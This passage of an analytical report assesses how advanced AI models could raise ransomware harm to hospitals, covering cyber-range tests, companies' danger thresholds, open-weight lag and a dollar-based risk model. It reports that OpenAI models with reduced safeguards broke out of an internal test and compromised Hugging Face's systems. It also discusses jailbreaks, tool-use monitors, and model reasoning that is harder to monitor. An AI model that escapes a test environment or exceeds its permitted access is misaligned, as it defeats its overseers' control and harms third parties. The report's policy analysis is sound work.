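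AISI's own staff also spent two weeks using several advanced models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's research platform, a defended cloud system. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including one that nobody had known about. The models' skills carried over to a realistic system, but specialists who knew the platform were guiding them. A criminal would lack that knowledge, but a hospital could use the same method to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does.

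### From a range to a hospital

The extra access in Zero Energy matters less for ransomware than it might seem, because affiliates who buy access also begin inside the network. The ranges model the affiliate's part of the crime fairly well, but they provide little evidence about the supply of access, which probably limits the number of attacks.

Irregular's results suggest that AI could increase that supply as well. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, and installing the latest updates does not protect a hospital from a flaw the manufacturer has not discovered. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, so some real systems are easier to enter than a carefully built range.

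The range tests had no defenders, so their results are more relevant to hospitals that are slow to investigate warnings. Zero Energy resembles the network of Ireland's health service in 2021, where nobody investigated the warnings as an attack. At the median speed of GPT-6.2 Astra, an attack that began on a Saturday evening would be over before noon on Sunday. A security team on duty day and night would have hours to respond, but staff who work only on weekdays might have no chance to respond before the attack ended.

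A hospital's size could help either the attacker or the defenders. A hospital has far more computers than The Last Ones, often including old equipment that is difficult to replace, so an attacker has more possible ways in. But the attacker also has more to search through and must reach many systems to cause a serious outage. The largest networks in the range tests were much smaller than a hospital group's, so the results can't show whether a model could manage an attack on that scale.

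Zero Energy provides no evidence on whether a model could cause lasting damage, and the goal of The Last Ones was to reach a database. To cause a long outage at a hospital, an attacker who had taken over the network would still have to lock the systems that staff depend on and deal with the backups, work that current groups often avoid. An agent that can work through a network for 15 hours could probably do some of this work, as JADEPUFFER's agent did on a much smaller scale.

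Success rates also have limited room to improve. In the Sophos survey, 54 to 66 per cent of attacks already succeeded, depending on the organisation's size. If the number of attempts stayed the same, an AI that never failed would therefore multiply successful attacks by only 1.5 to 1.9. The true factor could be larger, because victims don't notice every failed attempt. But once an attacker is inside a network, an AI that scores well on a range would probably help him most by letting him attack more victims in the same time.

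Because the safeguards were off, the results better indicate what a criminal could do with an equally capable open-weight model than with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, one would match it between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that the gap it measured may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

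### What people achieve with and without AI

None of these tests directly measures uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model's help, because none compares people who have that help with similar people who do not. Lyptus Research's work with security experts and AISI's timings of people only provide human performance to compare the models against.

A controlled study would randomly divide people of similar skill into two groups, give only one group an AI model, and have both attack the same simulated network within the same time limit. It would need to make this comparison at several skill levels and measure time as well as success, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 1 of 20 beginners succeeded alone and 8 of 20 succeeded with AI, the uplift would be 35 percentage points. If 14 of 20 professionals succeeded alone and 16 of 20 with AI, the uplift would be only 10 points.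 But if AI also halved the professionals' working time, they could carry out twice as many attacks, and a study that recorded only success rates would miss most of the effect.

Tests of a model working alone can reasonably substitute for tests of how much it helps complete beginners. Someone who could never break into a network like Zero Energy, but could start GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards and give it a goal, might go from almost no chance of success to a very high one. The same test result is much weaker evidence of how much the model would help an experienced affiliate, because he might already succeed on such a network and only save time.

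Real-world evidence is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on many tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to infer harm directly from test scores. But GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, and criminals need time to adopt new tools. In September 2026, Martin still reported no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of security fixes software makers were issuing.

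Two months later, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency found that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, letting them work on a larger scale, and cutting their costs, partly because capable open-weight models are cheap. The attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical criminal lacked.

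That pattern fits volume uplift much better than it fits the original research AISI saw in Zero Energy. It also means ordinary precautions, such as installing updates promptly and strictly controlling access, should still stop many of these attacks. But the NCSC's observation does not measure uplift, because some of the same criminals might have attacked the same victims without AI.

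## Company danger thresholds and who gets access to the strongest models

Criminals can't sign up for the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested, because the public version has safeguards against hacking requests. The companies that build the strongest models decide when such safeguards are necessary and who may use the models without them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a policy for these decisions, but the policies treat hacking very differently.

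### How the policies define dangerous hacking ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given "only a high level desired goal".

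OpenAI still used these definitions when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It had already begun to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published in April, sets one danger threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

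The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no threshold for hacking. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law.

| Policy | Level for hacking | What the level triggers |
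|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before public release, and safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI | Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security standards |
| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a written safety case with internal approval before release |
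| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | None | – |

None of the definitions mentions hospitals or measures harm to patients. OpenAI wants to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Medicare study implies roughly one death among its patients per attack on hospitals. Even if the true figure were three, it would take more than 300 attacks to cause a thousand deaths, and the Health Management Academy counted 12 disruptive attacks on US hospitals in 2025. OpenAI says its safeguards also cover many lesser harms.

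Anthropic's policy covers still larger events, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack on a group of 22 hospitals might kill ten or eleven Medicare patients. Total deaths would probably be below 50, but serious injuries could bring the combined count above it.

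OpenAI's High level probably matters more for hospitals than Critical. At High, OpenAI says it worries that a model could automate existing kinds of attack and greatly increase their number, which is volume uplift. Critical mainly covers new kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for. Most hospital ransomware is of a familiar kind, and the NCSC found that the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks did not depend on new weaknesses. OpenAI has treated some models as High since February 2026, seven months before it rated any model Critical.

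Google's policy could miss much of the harm from hospital ransomware. For some other dangers, including biological weapons, the policy has a lower tier for models that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. It has no such tier for hacking, though most hospital attacks would probably cause harm at that level. But Google's definition refers to expected harm, so many small attacks could in principle add up to a severe total. A model that made hospital attacks several times more frequent might therefore reach the hacking threshold, depending on how much harm Google considers severe.

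### Thresholds without numbers

The policies' most common weakness is that outsiders can't tell when a model has reached a danger threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

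The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped develop the ideal they used for comparison, so the overall scores reflect one organisation's view of good practice. They also assessed versions that predate the 2026 policies. But readers can easily check that the numbers are missing, and Google's 2026 policy still doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe.

A complete limit would specify both the severity of a harm and its maximum probability. A company might promise, to use invented numbers, that a model would have no more than a 1 per cent chance per year of causing attacks that kill 100 people. OpenAI's policy specifies a severity but no probability. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had met that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*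 made a similar complaint when the policy came out, calling the standard for High "super vague".

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for hacking can be hard. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI feared the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A threshold tied to the first test would have become useless within months.

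That is a good argument against fixing a test score in a policy meant to last for years, but a much weaker one against stating how much harm is acceptable, because a limit on deaths does not go out of date when models improve. The hard part is estimating the expected number of deaths from a test score, and a company without a method for this can't apply a limit on deaths either.

Another problem is that the company that wants to release a model also judges whether it is safe enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, welcomes the stronger security requirements but finds that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. Google may also consider what competitors have released, reasoning that its own model probably adds little risk if a similar one with few safeguards is already public. This reasoning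 is sound for any one release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them, a danger that Stelling and colleagues also point out.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy contains no hacking threshold that would have required the restriction.

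OpenAI similarly limited access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for security work, the same month. It offered the model only to verified researchers and organisations working in digital defence, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Two British ministers also wrote an open letter urging company boards to prioritise cybersecurity.

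The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that safeguards would pass some requests to a weaker model. By early July Fable 5 was available worldwide. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic allows some hacking-related requests, monitors others and blocks the rest.

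Anthropic also published a draft scale for jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others make a model much more dangerous. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to describe the difference. The number of known jailbreaks is a poor measure of the danger to hospitals, because one that lets an agent carry out a whole attack would matter more than a hundred that produce a rude answer or a fragment of harmless code.

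In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This arrangement lets defenders use abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public, but it works only if the company can recognise a criminal who applies under a false name or uses a legitimate customer's account.

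### The first models rated Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. It had rated no earlier model above High. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it released the model to the public.

The evidence included tests in which experts directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. In another test, it found and used two unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI was reporting those flaws to the software's maintainers.

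A rating of Critical sounds like a reason not to release a model at all, but OpenAI's policy allows release once safeguards are good enough. Several conditions followed:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse more hacking requests. In the company's tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version of these rules.
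- Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.
- Automatic monitors watch the model whenever it uses software tools, and they can stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorised.

The share of harmful requests that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent on OpenAI's own set of prompts. The test doesn't measure what share of real criminals the safeguards would stop, because a criminal can look for prompts that the company has not thought of.

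The monitors exist because a model can also do harm without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards broke out of an internal test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Limits on what customers can do would not have prevented this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respects restrictions better than its predecessor, but that its written reasoning has become harder to monitor.

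It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, while continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for a future version of Astra.

OpenAI says in its defence that it had put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting the run. *Path to Astra* explains in general terms what the safeguards must achieve, such as robustly preventing criminals from using the model to attack well-protected targets, but it sets no pass mark that outsiders could check Astra against. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices in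 late September, weeks after the release.

OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as Critical. That month it described its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a review before staff can use it and another before its public release, and the strongest models no longer have live internet access during training.

### When a test result matters for crime

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it can do, but the result matters for hospital ransomware only once criminals can use a model of similar ability. They could misuse the public version despite its safeguards, steal the model, or wait for an open-weight model that is as capable. Testers have bypassed the safeguards of both closed and open-weight models.

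The developer of a closed model keeps some control after a safeguard fails. It can ban a user, correct a weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic could investigate the 2025 extortion campaign because the criminal was using its service. AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options on release, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

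How long open-weight models take to catch up therefore matters a lot. AISI based its mid-2026 estimate of 4 to 7 months on matching each new open-weight model to the older closed model it most resembled.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
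| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

The estimate for short tasks is the more reliable of the two, because it uses 70 tasks, while AISI has only a few ranges. But only eight of those tasks are at expert level, so it is better evidence about ordinary hacking than about the most difficult work. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

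The biggest uncertainty is whether open-weight models can catch up after a sudden jump as quickly as they did during steady progress. The later test of Kimi K3 gave mixed evidence. The model completed The Last Ones soon after Mythos Preview did, but it failed every task that involved turning software flaws into working attacks.

Those tasks might take longer because Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, according to Epoch AI's review of the model. If open-weight models trail the trend by 4 to 7 months, they would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview on this skill, putting the date between about March and June 2027. They could also take longer than 4 to 7 months to match GPT-6.2 Astra if that model is ahead of the trend too.

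Affiliates may not need to wait that long, since many hospital networks are easier to attack than the hardest test targets. Cost could matter more to them than the extra skill of the strongest models. On tasks that both models always solved, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

### What defenders gained

The case for restricting a strong model at first is that defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before criminals have anything similar. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. Project Glasswing members had Mythos Preview for about two months before a model of the same class became public, and for longer before criminals could run an equally strong open-weight model.

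Hospitals usually can't repair the software in a scanner or a records system themselves, so how much they gain from early access depends heavily on their suppliers, and access is most useful when the manufacturer has it. *Path to Astra* does not name the first testers or mention hospitals. OpenAI's April programme for GPT-5.4-Cyber was for researchers and organisations working in digital defence, which describes a security company much better than a hospital. Such a company could still use the model on behalf of its hospital clients.

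The practical gain for defenders is less certain than the rise in test scores. Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. Defenders must discover a flaw before they can fix it, so their benefit depends largely on discovery. The ability to exploit flaws does help them decide which fixes are urgent, but it also helps attackers target hospitals that have not yet installed fixes for publicly known flaws.

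Defenders seem to have made some use of their head start. Martin reported that software makers were issuing a record number of security fixes by September 2026. AI was probably not responsible for all of them. When AISI tested its own research platform, staff and AI models together found and fixed several real problems.

A fix protects patients only after the hospital installs it. Suppose a manufacturer uses early access to a strong model to find a flaw in its laboratory software in May and issues a fix in June. The hospital has to test the fix and find a night when the laboratory can manage without the system, so it doesn't install it until October. If an open-weight model that can exploit the flaw appears in August, the hospital is exposed for two months.

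Many hospitals will struggle to do much in 4 to 7 months. The security rule that the US health department proposed in 2025 would give them 240 days, or about 8 months, to comply, even though it mostly requires basic precautions. A head start for defenders therefore helps most when an organisation already has security staff and can act on what a model finds. Small rural hospitals, whose patients have the furthest to travel during an outage, are among the least able to use it.

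Safeguards can also get in defenders' way. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the monitor may ask the user to review the action, but if a company has built Astra into its own software, the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If a hospital's security contractor were using such software to trace an intrusion, a false alarm could delay urgent work. Hugging Face defended itself partly with open-weight models, which no developer can switch off during an attack.

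## The SaferAI ransomware model: from test scores to expected losses

SaferAI has made the most detailed public attempt to use hacking test results to estimate harm. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues presented nine risk models that turn an AI system's test scores into an expected yearly loss in dollars. Two of the models cover ransomware attacks, one on small organisations and one on large ones.

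### Two ransomware scenarios and a baseline

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. With advice from four security experts, Murray and colleagues chose combinations that were realistic, had been common and seemed likely to become more dangerous with AI. The nine scenarios range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments. None is an attack on a hospital, though health care falls into a broad class of targets that also includes finance, commerce and information technology.

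In both ransomware scenarios, the attackers are a group of about ten people who work as affiliates, have about $1 million to spend, and both steal and lock data. The small victims have 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in yearly revenue, while the large ones have $250 million to $1 billion in revenue. The hospitals attacked in the Medicare study averaged $361 million in revenue, so a typical one would count as large. Clinics and the smallest rural hospitals are probably closer to the small victims.

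For small organisations, the baseline loss without AI is

**10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% chance of success × $815,000 = about $104 million**

Murray and colleagues round the loss per attack to $0.8 million and arrive at $102 million.

These inputs are rough. To get the ten groups, the researchers started with about 700 affiliates and estimated what share work in teams of ten, attack victims of this size, both steal and lock data, and use the scenario's method of entry. Each share is uncertain, and the plausible range is 1 to 40 for the number of groups and 75 to 500 a year for attempts.

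The researchers also checked whether the baseline implies believable criminal incomes. Under the baseline, each group member brings in about $210,000 a year in ransoms before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people who work as affiliates earned that much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that Chainalysis had then counted for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the assumed loss, and the check doesn't cover the rest, which is recovery costs such as repairs, staff time and lost business.

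### From test scores to expert estimates

The AI scores come from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

No data show how a score on either benchmark relates to the number of successful crimes, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the relationship. They approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated what value each uncertain factor in the small-organisation scenario would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and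 made a second, final set of estimates.

With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 such judgements per round. SaferAI's later post on the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, puts the cost of this one scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They also ran these simulated experts on the small-organisation scenario to compare their answers with those of the nine people.

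A computer then combines the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert thought plausible, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. If the experts are right, the results show how likely different losses are.

Converting a real test result into one of the difficulty levels loses a lot of information. The researchers ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI agent they knew of had solved five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would bring the total to 120, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore judging a system with rather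 different abilities from the one tested.

### Why small gains multiply

An attack in the small-organisation scenario consists of nine steps that must all succeed. The experts estimated the chance of success at each step assuming the attacker had completed the one before, so the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the nine probabilities.

In an example with invented percentages, an attacker has a 75 per cent chance of success at each of nine steps, so his chance of completing the attack is 0.75⁹, or 7.5 per cent. If AI raises his chance at each step to 80 per cent, his overall chance becomes 0.80⁹, or 13.4 per cent. A gain of five percentage points per step therefore makes a successful attack almost 80 per cent more likely.

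Multiplication also helps defenders. If better security cuts one of those nine chances from 80 to 20 per cent, the attacker's overall chance drops from 13.4 to 3.4 per cent, well below what it was without AI.

### Results for small organisations

With the AI of late 2025, expected losses exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They were higher still with AI that had saturated the benchmarks, meaning it could reliably solve their tasks.

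The table shows the most likely value of each factor for ransomware against small organisations. The two AI columns use the simulated experts' estimates, and the last two rows are products of the unrounded values.

| Small organisations | No AI | AI of late 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that all nine steps succeed | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
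| Loss per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | About 280 | About 620 |
| Loss per year | $104 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

At the late-2025 level, no step's chance of success rises by more than about 11 percentage points, but the overall chance rises by 70 per cent. The loss per attack hardly changes, so nearly all the growth in losses comes from more frequent attacks. In the experts' workshop, some argued that AI can add little to the damage because an attacker who gets far enough into a small organisation can already reach most of its systems.

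These products are easy to follow, but Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound. In their simulation, the most likely yearly loss is $103 million with late-2025 AI and $196 million at saturation, nearly twice as much. These figures aren't comparable with the baseline, which is a single product of best guesses. Multiplying several very uncertain numbers in a simulation produces mostly fairly low results and a few enormous ones, so the most common result is well below the average. The $103 million figure therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect, even though it almost equals the baseline.

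The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. The simulation's 90 per cent range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year for late-2025 AI and from $30 million to $2.9 billion at saturation.

The estimate for attempts looks especially doubtful. The simulated experts expected AI to raise attempts by only 8 per cent at first and 25 per cent at saturation, reasoning that more attacks bring more risk of getting caught. But the criminal whom Anthropic caught in 2025 may have attacked 17 or more organisations within a month. At that rate, one person with an AI agent would attack about 200 a year, as many as the baseline assumes for a group of ten. He saved work by not locking any of his victims' data, but 8 per cent still seems too low.

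The human experts disagreed about how many newcomers AI would attract. Some argued that getting accepted by an established group is a bigger obstacle for would-be affiliates than technical skill, since LockBit, for example, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone, though they would lack a name that victims fear. Coveware's figures do not settle the question, since the share of its cases involving lone attackers fell sharply during 2026.

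### Large organisations

For large organisations, AI barely changed the number of groups and only modestly increased each group's successful attacks. The researchers had paired the two ransomware scenarios to look for target uplift, in which AI lets criminals take on bigger victims, but found no clear sign of it. That would be good news for hospitals, because deaths per attack depend heavily on how many hospitals an attack reaches.

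However, the evidence for it is weak. Expected losses from attacks on large organisations fell below the baseline with late-2025 AI, and Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the simulation calculates the average as

**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

The simulated experts often narrowed the ranges, which can lower the average ransom even when an expert expects ransoms to rise. As an invented example, suppose the baseline ransom is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.2 million to $9 million, which gives an average of $2.2 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely ransom to $1.1 million but narrows the range to between $0.6 million and $1.6 million, the average falls by half, to $1.1 million.

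The simulated experts also gave a real reason for a fall: the AI tools of 2025 could mislead skilled criminals and slow them down. This was plausible then, but is less plausible for models that can take over a hardened test network without help.

### Human and simulated experts

In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans expected much larger increases in losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by less than 6 per cent on average. They disagreed more about the number of attacking groups, the number of attempts and the loss per attack, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower.

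These differences also multiply. If the simulated experts put each of those three quantities at 45 per cent of the human experts' figure, their total would be about 9 per cent of the human total.

It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth. A few very high estimates pulled the human average above at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. One person seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. But the simulated experts sometimes expected less harm from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one, which makes little sense when the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can. If the simulated experts were also too cautious in the eight scenarios that no human group assessed, the estimated losses there are too low, including those for large organisations.

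### What dollars leave out

Murray and colleagues measured harm in dollars because they wanted one unit for nine very different crimes, and they acknowledge that cyberattacks can also kill people. They mention patients only once in their summary of the experts' workshop, where someone suggested that criminals with better AI might extract larger ransoms by threatening to harm patients. Even then, the harm counted only as a reason for victims to pay more.

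The conclusion can depend on whether harm is measured in attacks, financial losses or deaths. In a hypothetical year, 100 attacks hit clinics, which have no inpatients and suffer no deaths, and 10 attacks hit hospitals, causing 10 deaths. If AI doubles the attacks on clinics and leaves those on hospitals unchanged, total attacks rise from 110 to 210 and financial losses also rise, but deaths stay at 10. The two ransomware models predict a similar pattern, with most of the growth among small victims. Small rural hospitals would be the main exception to the pattern of more attacks without more deaths, because an outage there can leave patients with a very long journey to care.

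Someone could adapt the model to hospitals by replacing the loss per attack with deaths per attack and estimating the other factors for hospital networks. The benchmarks would help little in estimating deaths per attack. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate recovery costs because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but the harm to patients depends much more on how well wards can work with paper records.

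### Fixed defences and other objections

The risk models assume that defences stay the same while attackers' AI improves, because Murray and colleagues think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This may be true of a small hospital, but software makers were issuing record numbers of security fixes by September 2026. A single defensive improvement that blocks one of the nine steps could cancel much of the predicted growth.

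A commenter on SaferAI's post, Fabien, argued that the risk models also leave out how people react to one another. Many more criminals would join in if attacks became very profitable, and as losses mounted, victims would spend more on security until criminals ran out of easy targets. He suspected that experts would give better estimates if SaferAI asked them directly for the total damage, because they could take these reactions into account.

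SaferAI accepted that this is probably the biggest drawback of its approach. It replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked only for a total may each have a different kind of attack in mind. It would like to try both methods and check one against the other, but has lacked the time and money.

Fabien's criticism is convincing when applied to the dollar totals. For example, the baseline assumes that 30 per cent of victims pay, whereas GuidePoint found just under 21 per cent in late 2026. Putting 21 per cent into the formula lowers the loss per attack by only about 6 per cent, because most of the loss is recovery cost. But the lower payment rate also cuts the criminals' income by almost a third, and the formula cannot show whether that would make some of them give up.

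For hospitals, though, separate factors are more useful than a single total. Anyone who doubts the estimate for attempts can change it and recalculate the result, and an expert's overall dollar figure could not be converted into harm to patients. SaferAI compares its work to the first systematic estimate of nuclear accident risk, from 1975. American regulators partly rejected that study four years later, but it had correctly identified the kind of minor failures that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing decisions about AI and hacking on Bayesian networks, the type of linked probability model that SaferAI uses.

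Murray and colleagues also did not model rare disasters separately, and none of their scenarios is a self-spreading attack like WannaCry. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers such attacks. In a small 2025 survey, GovAI asked security experts and forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write the powerful code that such an attack needs. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. This damage threshold is also in dollars, but WannaCry disrupted dozens of hospital trusts at once, so a larger worm could do much more harm to patients than the SaferAI scenarios suggest.

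### Comparison with real attacks

An advantage of numerical predictions is that data can show them to be wrong. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly figures show no change. That would be a clear reason to review the model. When SaferAI published its post, it had not yet compared its risk models with data on real incidents.

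The table above implies that late-2025 AI would lead to 2.2 times as many successful attacks on small organisations. As a rough comparison, criminals claimed about 50 per cent more victims of all sizes in 2025. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the risk model assumes that every attacker in the scenario uses AI and gets past its safeguards. If only a third did, there would be 1.4 times as many successful attacks. The Health Management Academy's count of disruptive attacks on US hospitals stayed flat, which fits the prediction of little change for large organisations but would also fit slow adoption of AI by criminals.

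The late-2025 estimates are now badly out of date. They rest on the Cybench score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55 per cent of the tasks it attempted, and the BountyBench score of an even older OpenAI system. The researchers thought at the time that the BountyBench score probably understated what newer systems could do. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of Sonnet 4.5 by April 2026, and some open-weight models now match Claude models newer than Sonnet 4.5 on short tasks.

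The column for saturated benchmarks is therefore probably a better guide to the strongest models of December 2026, though its figures may still be too low. A benchmark cannot distinguish a system that can only just complete the hardest task from one that could do far more. Fabien similarly thought that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores gave little indication of its likely impact. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks is probably the ransomware model's main limitation, and it is working on adding results from cyber ranges and records of real incidents.

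## Which capability thresholds would change the frequency or severity of attacks

AI already seems to be making ransomware crime faster, and it may soon let many beginners take part. Both changes would mainly make attacks more frequent. Attacks would become much deadlier if AI helped criminals disable many hospitals at once, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

The five thresholds in the table describe what attackers would achieve, unlike the AI companies' danger thresholds, so it is easier to see where each one enters the formula for yearly harm.

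| Threshold | Factor that changes most | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled criminals work faster | Attempts per attacker | Very probably |
| Beginners can complete an attack on a weakly defended organisation | Number of attackers | In tests, but not clearly in real crime |
| A model succeeds against active defenders | Probability of success, and harm through larger victims | Not shown |
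| Many attacks run at once, faster than recovery teams and nearby hospitals can absorb | Harm per attack | No sign of it |
| A model finds new flaws in software that many hospitals share | Probability of success and harm per attack | Models find such flaws, but no known hospital outage has resulted |

Watching only one of these would be a mistake, because Murray and colleagues found that no single factor of the formula explained most of AI's effect across their nine risk models. They also found that AI did not consistently help amateurs more than experts, or experts more than amateurs.

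### Skilled criminals work faster

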